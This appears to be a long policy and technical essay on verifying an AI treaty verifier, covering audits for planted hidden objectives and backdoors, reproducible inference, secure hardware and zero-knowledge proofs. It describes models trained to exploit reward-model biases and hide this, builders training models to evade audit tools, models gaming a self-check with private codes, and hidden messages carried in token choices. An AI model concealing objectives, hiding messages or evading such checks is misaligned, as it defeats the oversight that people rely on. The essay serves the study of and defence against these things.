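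1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

These translations helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated a Russian prompt into English but left the answer in Russian. The researchers later found such examples in the data.

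The translations also contain many false details. For a text on Korean history, they included a historical source that the text never mentions. They were more often right about general themes and about claims that the tool repeated at several points in a text.

Auditors can check a text translation of a model's activations by altering the activations and watching the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, although without the code it always gave an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the translation at one point in the code, then converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations at that point, it gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. The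 translation had therefore captured something that influenced the answer. The method is not dependable, because a similar edit meant to change the rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time, and the odd-number experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

### Hunting for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave auditors a model they had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective. They first trained a Claude model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

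Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The contest therefore could not show whether access to the weights or to the data had made the difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later separated the two. Their auditor was an AI agent that succeeded only if its report established that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent with the translation tool and no training data succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

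Searching the training data was much easier. When the agent could search the main body of training text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. In that setting, the translation tool added nothing. Agents that also had the data from later stages of training did worse, because they assumed the fault lay there and mostly searched the wrong files.

The translation tool also had to be trained on activations from the right layer. Its output mentioned reward models when that layer was just before the model's midpoint, but only individual biases when it was two-thirds of the way through. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew from earlier work which layer to try, but a rival looking for an unknown loyalty would not.

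AuditBench covers more kinds of hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, producing 56 models. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a mild method or a strong one that also penalised confessions. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

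| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: activations shifted towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

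Text completion, user sampling and prefilling work without examining the model's internals. They reached these rates only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. User sampling, in which the auditor has the model write the user's side of a conversation, exposed the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. The invented users said they worked for Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. None of the tools that use activations helped with that model.

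Tools that use activations did help with some easier cases, raising the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the mild training. On models with the strong training, they lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. One reason is that a tool can mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases the agent failed to use a good clue from a tool. For example, sparse features pointed to programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

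The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and received the strong training. The average success rate on them was 22 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. A more capable agent would probably do better, but an inspector could not accuse a government based on ten guesses. Every model in AuditBench also hides something, so the benchmark cannot measure how often auditors would accuse a model that hides nothing.

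Translation tools have improved since May. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the tool read several layers and positions at once and reduced its false claims. They tested it on tasks such as detecting when a model had made something up without saying so. Every score rose early in training, but some fell as training continued, so an auditor can't assume that a tool with a better reconstruction score is better at finding deception.

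### Anthropic's change of priorities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the goal of interpretability as something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus to safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It was having more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic already ran monitors based on this method, but the team did not think these tools were reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

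Both teams study models that their own companies built. They have the weights and can ask colleagues about the training, and nobody is trying to make them fail. A rival government would have fewer of these advantages and would need a more complete answer.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it less useful to require a treaty verifier to give reasons with each finding, because more of the reasoning behind a finding may never appear in the text.

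Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. He thinks earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In one image model, people could understand almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, they could understand 99 to 100 per cent of them.

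If Cammarata is right, auditing will become much easier, but a rival would still worry about the neurons that nobody can explain. In a model with ten million neurons, explaining 99 per cent of them would still leave 100,000 unexplained.

Some connections between neurons are useless or even harmful to a network, and seem to be by-products of fitting so much into a limited space (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Anthropic researchers found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. A trigger also goes unused until the right file arrives, so an auditor could easily mistake it for one of these connections.

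### When the builder wants the audit to fail

In the experiments so far, the people who planted the behaviour also wanted to learn how to find it. A hostile builder could test its model against every published audit tool and keep training until the tools found nothing. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models only to resist questions and prefilled replies, yet under the stronger version of this training, the tools that use activations also stopped helping. A builder who trained directly against those tools might hide the behaviour even better.

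The translation tool's self-check, in which one copy of a model rebuilds activations from another copy's description, is also open to abuse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that models can pass this test with a vague summary or a private code that only the two copies can decode. Training models to pass the test taught them to game it rather than describe the activations more faithfully. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their own tools by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The scores hardly fell, so there was little sign of a code, but nobody had been trying to create one.

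A simpler kind of audit has the same weakness. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes a black-box check for text classifiers that give a reason for each label. The check looks for reasons that don't fit the text, because a planted trigger often changes the label without producing a reason that fits. It worked well against four families of attack that weren't designed to evade it. When the attacker also disguised the reasons, part of the signal disappeared, and the paper concludes that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates".

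The rival also has to decide whose tools to trust. Beijing could hardly rely on an American company's tools to clear an American model without checking the tools too. If it built its own, it might still depend partly on the model's developer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model trained to explain itself usually does better than a different model trained to explain it, even a much more capable one. The best explainer for a suspect model is therefore likely to be a copy of that model, and the developer could try to prepare the model so that its copies explain it badly.

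Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. Training rewards the translator for capturing everything in the activation, so it may reveal things the original model would lie about. But they warn that some information, possibly including a backdoor's trigger, may be impossible to put into words. Other methods that examine the network's mechanisms might still detect such a trigger.

Better tools cannot completely solve the problem either. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that the builder of some simple kinds of network can plant a trigger that no feasible test will find, even if the inspector has full access to the weights.

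An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model hides something, and an audit finds hidden behaviour in 22 per cent of the models that have it, as in the hardest AuditBench group. If the audit never flags a clean model, finding nothing lowers Beijing's suspicion from 50 per cent to 44. Even an audit with text completion's 58 per cent success rate would lower it only to 30. To lower suspicion to 1 per cent, the audit would have to catch about 99 per cent of hidden behaviours.

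The builder must take a serious risk to provide even this weak reassurance. An auditor needs the weights, or close access to them, and anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it, adapt it for other uses or search for documents that fool it. Unlike the spare set of seismic equipment under the 1990 protocol, a copied file can't be given back. The builder could instead keep the weights in a monitored data centre and let the rival's auditors work there, but the auditors would then have to bring in their best tools, and the builder might learn how those tools work.

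Larger models also take more computation to audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues spent a day and a half on 16 high-end chips on the main stage of training a translator for an open model with 27 billion weights. The translator generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so checking a verifier's activations throughout a one-million-token file would produce about 500 million tokens of commentary, much of it wrong in its details. In practice, auditors would have to check a sample of the tokens, and they could easily miss the few that contain a trigger.

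### Training the model together

The two governments could avoid auditing a rival's model by training one jointly. They would agree on the training text and the program, and publish hashes of both. The initial weights and the order of the text are random, so each side would supply random numbers and the program would combine them, which would prevent either side from choosing a starting point that suited it. If both sides could also confirm that the agreed program produced the final weights, they would know where those weights came from without having to understand them.

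This replaces inspecting weights with inspecting data, which people can at least read and search. The audits of the Marks model suggest that this helps, since searching the right data worked much better than reading activations. But that model's odd behaviour gave the agent an idea of what to search for. A well-made trigger produces no odd behaviour, so the auditor would have no obvious search term.

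There is also far too much text to read, since a person reading one token a second would need more than 300,000 years to get through 10 trillion. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour with 40,000 documents, which would be one in every 250,000 if the agreed text contained 10 billion. They might have less effect mixed with so much other text than they did in a separate stage of training. Still, the faulty Russian examples show that even a company with no wish to deceive itself can miss a flaw in its own data until the finished model misbehaves.

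The parties could train the model only on text archived before anyone proposed the treaty, and let either side remove any document without giving a reason. That would make it much harder to plant a trigger meant for the treaty. It could also make the model a less capable verifier, because a state could remove everything about its own past weapons programmes, and the model would then know less about how that state cheats.

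Joint training also makes it possible to build a model that is easier to audit. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes RECAP, a method that trains a model so that probes can read chosen content from its activations. In a small artificial setting, probes could read 37 per cent of the chosen content before this training and 100 per cent after it. The method also worked on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. Two governments could use RECAP to keep certain things readable, such as which country the model takes a file to come from. A hidden trigger would not be among the things they chose, but a probe for the country might still show that the model was treating files from one side differently.

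The main drawback is reduced capability. Each government's companies would have to either reveal their best training methods to a rival or accept a weaker model, and most would probably choose the weaker model.

### Separate audits by each side

If both governments hold the weights, each can audit them with its own secret tools, which a builder could not train against. Auditors also find different things with different tools. In AuditBench, the agent recognised the model that cared strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with Petri's reports. It recognised the model that deferred to users even when they were wrong in 17 runs with ordinary chat and 41 with Petri's reports.

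A second audit raises the detection rate only moderately when each audit is weak. Two audits that each catch 22 per cent of hidden behaviours would together catch 39 per cent if they were independent, and fewer if both governments learned interpretability from the same published papers.

Secret tools can still produce evidence that both sides accept. If Beijing's auditors find a phrase that makes the verifier clear an obvious violation, they can give Washington the phrase to test without explaining how they found it. But if Washington's auditors say their secret tools found nothing in a model built by an American company, Beijing learns very little.

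### Small models and old ones

A smaller model has fewer places to hide a trick and takes fewer resources to audit, but it has to be very small for this to help much. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 3, a Chinese open model. OpenAI's partly readable sparse models are far smaller.

An old model is more promising, since a trigger meant for the treaty is unlikely in a model that predates it. The model could still have a more general loyalty, perhaps because its training text contains more praise of one country's laboratories than another's. An old model will also fall behind the AI systems that a host uses to disguise its records, and updating it requires further training.

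Further training is easier to audit than a whole model, because auditors can compare the new version with the old one. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped them find planted behaviours, including backdoors, from the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a network. This is a limitation in a benchmark, but it would help with treaty verification. Two governments could start from an open model released before the treaty, train it together on a modest set of documents about inspections, and audit only what that training changed.

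They would also need audit tools that work on the updated model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new translator for every altered copy would cost more than the audit, so it tests a translator built for the original model on copies that hide a secret word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their translators generally work well across versions, though they did not study this carefully.

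### What result would show that audits work

Interpretability has a reasonable chance of making that last arrangement trustworthy, because the builder has little to gain from attacking the old model and the new training is small enough to study. It is much less likely to make a leading model trustworthy if one rival trained it alone.

A contest could test such audits. Teams from both countries would plant loyalties and triggers in several hundred models, knowing every tool the auditors would use and free to train against all of them. The organisers would mix in clean models to measure false alarms. If auditors miss none of n doctored models, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on their miss rate is about 3/n. They would therefore have to find the planted behaviour in all of about 300 doctored models to demonstrate the 99 per cent detection rate Beijing needs. A perfect score on AuditBench's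 56 models would only put the limit at about 5 per cent. After the first round, the teams should study how the auditors caught them and try again, as a real adversary would.

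## Having both sides confirm the same computation

An audit checks a file of weights, but on the day of an inspection the host could still run a different model, or type in "no violation" without running any model. If the United States and China have agreed on a model, a prompt and the settings, each can run the model on its own chips with the same input file, then compute a hash of the output and some of the activations behind it. If the hashes match, neither side has to trust the other's machine, because a false result would have to appear on both machines to produce a match.

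This works only if the agreed model produces exactly the same numbers wherever it runs, and by default it doesn't.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 10^8 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. The order of addition therefore changes the answer:

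(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

Most of a model's work is adding up long lists of products. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, often cuts a list into pieces, adds up the pieces at the same time and then combines the totals. How it cuts the list can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server is handling together. A verifier's numbers for one file can therefore change because other files arrived at the same moment. In September 2025, the American company Thinking Machines Lab argued that varying batch size was the main reason results vary, as Willison (2025) reported. Many engineers had previously blamed random timing inside the chip.

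The result also depends on the type of chip. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works out how Nvidia's GPUs add by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. One generation adds eight products at a time to the running total, and the next adds sixteen. In one example where the exact answer is 0.002, an A100 chip returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0.

Such errors change a model's text only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, but once one token differs, everything after it may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times, with random word selection turned off, and produced 80 different outputs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), between 31 and 100 per cent of test problems got different outputs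 on at least two of three GPU types, depending on the model and the test. Using extra precision to make the rounding errors ten times smaller makes these token changes about ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them.

Most YES or NO verdicts would stay the same at different batch sizes. But a host with a borderline file could rerun the verifier at different batch sizes until it got the verdict it wanted, and then truthfully report that the agreed model had produced it. The two sides also could not tell an accidental mismatch from a forgery.

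The inputs must also match character for character. The standard template for one of Meta's Llama models inserts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests across two calendar days, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts gave different outputs on different chips, but the cause was the changed date rather than the chips.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

One remedy is to make the order of addition independent of the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released kernels that always add in the same order. Kernels are small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. The new kernels slowed the lab's test by 61.5 per cent. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on them and reduced the average slowdown to 34 per cent, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In one of their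 tests, SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in its normal mode and the same output every time in the new mode.

The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured SGLang with eleven requests running together. When one of them needed repeatable output, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and total speed fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. The paper's alternative generates text at full speed, replays it in fixed-size blocks, and goes back to the last matching token if the replay differs. More than half of requests never needed to go back. The Chinese company DeepSeek says that its V4 model runs on repeatable kernels with minimal slowdown. Even running at half speed would hardly matter for a treaty verifier that reads a few hundred files a day.

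These methods work only if both sides use the same type of chip, which is awkward for rivals. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and China would probably rather use its own.

To get matching results from different chips, engineers have to specify every step of the addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library called RepOps that does this. RepOps increased the running time of a 1-billion-weight Llama model by 58 per cent on an A100, and that of an 8-billion-weight Llama model by 98 per cent on an A100 with more memory. It also runs on only one GPU at a time, and the largest models need many.

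Cooper and colleagues built a faster system that fixes the order of operations in the large multiplications that make up most of the computation, but not in the attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones. They tested three models on four sets of problems each. In eleven of the twelve combinations, all three GPU types produced the same text, and in the twelfth, one token out of 381,426 differed. But the scores behind the text matched exactly between an H100 and the other chips at only about a tenth of positions. Two governments with different chips could therefore compare hashes of the text, but not yet hashes of the activations.

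### Recording the conditions instead

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) leaves the host's software unchanged and records everything that determines the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. With all of these fixed, repeated runs on Nvidia GPUs gave identical numbers, except with certain kernels for compressed weights, in which the order of addition depends on timing.

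Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. For one block of a small Qwen model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. The program is slow, but it would let China check an American GPU's work on Chinese processors. So far it covers only Nvidia chips and one simple type of model, and most leading models use a more complicated design.

The rounding errors can then be evidence of undeclared work. If a host secretly processes extra work alongside the declared work, the batch size changes, which usually changes the numerical results. Repeatable kernels would remove this clue, because their results do not depend on the batch size. For a treaty that limits AI computation, the inspector might therefore prefer the host to use ordinary kernels and keep good records.

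### Checks that tolerate small differences

A looser check accepts results that nearly match. Karvonen and colleagues have both sides use the same random seed, so that chance affects token selection in the same way. The checking side runs the host's text through its own copy of the model and measures how far each token scored below the one that copy would have chosen. Over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. With about 300 tokens, the method can almost perfectly distinguish the agreed model from a version with heavily compressed weights.

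*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation, based on measured differences between four types of GPU. This method added 0.3 per cent to the running time of a model with 8 billion weights. The researchers then attacked their own system, trying to alter the answer with changes small enough to stay within the tolerances. None of these attacks succeeded. When they used looser tolerances from the theory of worst-case rounding, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks succeeded.

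Tolerant checks suit a customer who suspects a supplier of swapping in a cheaper model, because the swap affects thousands of tokens. Exact matching is worth the extra effort for a treaty, because a verdict may be a single token, and a forged NO on a borderline file could fall within the tolerance. The tolerance could also be used to hide a message, much as Simmons's choice between two keys was. If an honest run could produce either of two tokens at one position in fifty, a 1,000-token report has room for about 20 hidden bits.

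### Finding the step where two runs part

If the hashes don't match, each side will blame the other. A neutral referee could rerun the whole computation, but then both sides would have to trust the referee's large computer. Arun and colleagues reduce the referee's work to one small step.

Suppose the dispute is about a training run of a million steps. Each side saves its results at 100 evenly spaced points and sends the referee hashes of them. The referee finds the first point where the hashes differ, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. Both sides rerun that stretch and send 100 more hashes, which narrows it to 100 steps, and a third round identifies a single step. Each side repeats only about 1 per cent of the run. Both sides then send hashes of every operation within the disputed step, and the referee finds the first operation where their inputs match but their outputs differ. The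 referee performs that operation and sees who is wrong.

Even the largest operation can be split into parts that need only dozens of megabytes of memory, and Arun and colleagues point out that the parties can keep dividing it. In principle they could get down to a single multiplication, which the Apple IIe from the warhead prototype could check. The parties could therefore use a computer that engineers can fully understand to settle a dispute about a model that nobody understands.

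An honest side always wins such a dispute. If both sides report false results, the referee exposes one as false and accepts the other. This is a serious weakness in a commercial market, where two suppliers might collude, but rival governments have little reason to agree on a false result. Both sides also need the data, which is a harder condition to meet. The referee must also see the inputs to the disputed operation, which may reveal something about the host's file.

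### Rechecking a sample

For a treaty on AI, the verifier might read logs from thousands of machines every day, and the inspector could not afford to rerun everything. It can instead wait until the host has published hashes of all its results, choose k of them at random and rerun those. If the host has forged a fraction f of the results, the chance of catching at least one forgery is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

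If the host forges 1 per cent of its results and the inspector rechecks 300, the chance of catching at least one forgery is about 95 per cent. This is the rule for perfect test scores applied in reverse. The total number of results makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the number rechecked. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that forges one result in 1,000. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, rerunning that many average-length requests in a day would take about three server processors running at 60 per cent of their peak speed. Imitating a GPU's rounding would probably raise this to at least thirty processors.

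Spot checks are much weaker against a host that cheats only once. If the host forges one of 1,000 verdicts and the inspector rechecks 300, the chance of catching the forgery is 30 per cent. A warhead treaty with 300 verdicts should therefore have both sides rerun every one. Sampling suits violations that must be large to be worthwhile, such as a banned training run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

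### A secret input in a jointly guarded room

Everything so far assumes that the inspector is allowed to see the file. If the file holds warhead data or a company's training code, the inspector cannot take it home and rerun the verifier.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing clusters that both sides physically secure. The host would publish a hash of each secret input when it first ran the verifier. Later the inspector would pick some runs, and the host would send their inputs, encrypted, to the cluster. The cluster would check the inputs against the published hashes, rerun the verifier and report only whether the results matched.

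Both sides must then trust the chips inside the cluster. The inspector fears a chip that reports false matches, and the host fears one that stores the host's secrets. Exact arithmetic helps the inspector because the cluster could contain one machine with American chips and another with Chinese chips, so a false match would get through only if both machines reported it. This requires chips from different makers to produce identical numbers, which Cooper and colleagues describe as an open problem.

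A second machine does not protect the host from leaks, since either machine could leak. The host would have to rely on a room with shielding against radio signals and no outside connections, and on a rule that the machines never leave it intact. How to check a finished chip against its design, the problem that worried the Russian warhead engineers, is still unsolved. Baker and colleagues list both this check and the clusters themselves among the things engineers still have to develop.

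### Relying on a chip's signature

A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, would let the host keep the file in its own building. Duddu and He describe the signing procedure, called attestation. The inspector sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a hash of the program in its protected area, combines it with the random number, and signs both with a secret key stored in its hardware. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. The random number shows that the signed statement is not a recording from an earlier inspection.

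The signature is reliable only if that key stays secret and the chip's manufacturer is honest. China would have to consider that the United States might compel an American company to vouch for a fake chip or add a backdoor for extracting data. If China supplied the chips, the United States would have the same worry.

The host also possesses the chip, possibly for years. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from parts costing less than $1,000, placed it between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys, including one that Intel machines use for attestation. With such a key, a host could run any program and sign a statement that it had run the agreed verifier. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attackers who have physical access, as a treaty host does.

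A trusted execution environment is therefore weak evidence when it sits in the host's own building. It would be more useful inside the jointly guarded cluster, where guards make a physical attack difficult and the signature gives some protection if they miss something.

### Proving the result without showing the input

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the chip problem because their guarantee rests on mathematical assumptions rather than on trust in a manufacturer or a guard. The host runs the verifier on its own machine and produces a file that proves a statement such as "the agreed model, given the input with this hash, outputs NO". The inspector checks the proof with its own program on its own computer and learns nothing else about the input. The host can write the proving software itself, because faulty software would produce a proof that fails the check.

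Proving a computation used to take too much work to be practical. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that it took at least 10,000 times as much work as performing the computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a much larger model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for an older system, zkLLM.

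| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token | About 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

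None of these is ready for a treaty. Sable's proofs reveal some intermediate values from the computation, so they would not protect a secret file. FlashProve hides the model's weights from customers who know the input. Under a treaty, both governments would have the weights and only the host would know the input, so the proof would need to hide the input instead. The same mathematics can do this, but somebody has to build and check that version.

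By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single token that follows the text, which is enough for a one-word verdict but would be a drawback for a long report. The length of the text is a more serious obstacle. Sable took 398 seconds for a text of 16,384 tokens, and about half of that work grows with the square of the length. If the time keeps growing this way, a file of a million tokens would take one GPU more than eight days. A government could use many GPUs, but it would probably prove only the verdicts that mattered most.

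Storage requirements are also large. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which adapts the method to commercial services, needs about 32 bytes per weight, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model as large as Maverick.

The model also has to change, because Sable proves statements about a version of it that uses only whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so this version would also give matching results in an ordinary rerun on any chip. But its outputs can differ from the original's. On a standard collection of text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. For two newer Qwen models, scores on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests stayed within 2 percentage points of the original's. The two governments would have to test and audit the whole-number version, because they would be accepting its verdicts.

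For the next few years, the guarded cluster looks like the most practical choice for long secret files. It depends on the kinds of seals and guards that treaties already use, and it can run large models at close to normal speed. Zero-knowledge proofs are better for short inputs, and the computation they require is falling quickly enough that they could become the more practical choice for long files too.

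### An honest computation on a dishonest file

All these methods establish that the agreed model ran on the agreed input and gave the stated output. If the weights contain a trigger, it will fire in both Washington's and Beijing's copies, and the hashes will match even though the verdict is false. If the model misreads laboratory records, both copies will misread them in the same way.

A rerun also cannot show that the host supplied truthful input. A published hash stops the host from changing a file later, but not from writing a false one to begin with. For example, the host could give the verifier a training log that omits a run that violated the treaty.

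Baker and colleagues distinguish between confirming that declared computations happened as the host described and confirming that no undeclared ones took place. Rerunning the computations can confirm the first. For the second, they suggest devices that record the data passing between chips, and power meters that show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity a data centre used. They also want inspectors to look for hidden data centres, with help from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

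Inspectors can measure chips and electricity to verify a treaty on AI, but a biological weapons verifier that reads annual reports and purchase records has no comparable physical quantity to measure. If a laboratory never recorded what it did, both governments can run the same model on the same documents and get the same hash without learning what happened there.

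## Capable systems whose findings a simple program can check

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm within a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. For a number with hundreds of digits, the search can take thousands of years of processor time, while a phone can still multiply the factors almost instantly. If a general model supplied the factors, nobody would need to know who trained it or whether its weights contained a trigger, because anyone could detect wrong factors by multiplying them.

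The factors are a checkable certificate, which is data supplied with a finding so that a small program can confirm it. The program must be sound, meaning that it rejects every false claim whatever certificate comes with it, and complete, meaning that every true claim has a certificate the program accepts. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of soundness that allows a small, known chance of accepting a false claim. But soundness has to hold even against an opponent who has read the checker's specification and has unlimited computing power. The neural networks for warhead inspection had no such guarantee, since a host with a copy of the weights could search for a fake that passes.

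### Programs that supply certificates

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that attach a certificate to every answer. One example resembles the graph-colouring test that Shumailov and colleagues gave to a Google model, but with two colours instead of three. The program decides whether each point of a graph can be coloured red or green so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The certificate is the colouring if one exists, and otherwise a loop with an odd number of links. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need to be both red and green. The user needs to understand only why such a loop rules out a valid colouring, not why every graph without one contains such a loop.

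With three colours, a colouring still proves that the answer is "yes". But nobody knows of a type of short certificate that can prove every "no" answer, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

McConnell and colleagues point out that the user needs to see only the checker's code, so the program that finds the answers can stay secret. Tampering with that program doesn't matter, because any answer that passes the check is correct. Two rival states could therefore search for violations with their best secret models and show each other only the checker. Checkers are often simple enough to prove correct, as Rizkallah did in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*.

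Certificates conflict, however, with the one-bit outputs that protect a host's secrets. A bare yes or no includes no evidence, so checking it takes about as much work as computing it again. A certificate makes the output longer, and a model that can choose between valid certificates can use that choice to send a hidden message. In a graph made of twenty separate pieces, swapping red and green within any piece gives another valid colouring. The choice among the resulting 2^20 colourings can carry 20 bits, much as Simmons's signatures carried hidden numbers. Requiring the first point in each piece to be red would leave only one valid colouring and close the channel.

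### Proofs that a small program can check

The computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to software in 1997. In his method, proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the recipient's rules, such as never reading memory outside an agreed area. The recipient checks the proof with a small program of its own, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier.

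This could help with Sandia's plan, in which the inspector writes the program that runs on the host's warhead detector. A long examination of the program also gives the host time to prepare dishonest hardware. If the program came with a proof that it always outputs one bit after a fixed number of steps, the host might need only minutes to examine it.

Mathematicians use similar checkers. In Lean, people write proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel must confirm every step. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that, in a system of this type, bugs in the software that searches for a proof cannot create a theorem that the kernel would reject. Carneiro writes that Lean's designers kept its kernel simple partly because people periodically found errors in an older system, Rocq, caused by interactions between the many features in its kernel.

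AI systems now produce proofs far too long for people to check by reading. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved on paper in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof has 13 million lines and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It had no accompanying paper, and its roughly 17 million lines of Lean would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

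The Lean community confirmed the Riemann proof a day later. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the four questions the community had to answer: whether the Lean version of the hypothesis means the same as the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that version, and whether it exploits an error in the kernel. None of these questions is about Claude, so the result would be just as certain if a hostile government had trained the model.

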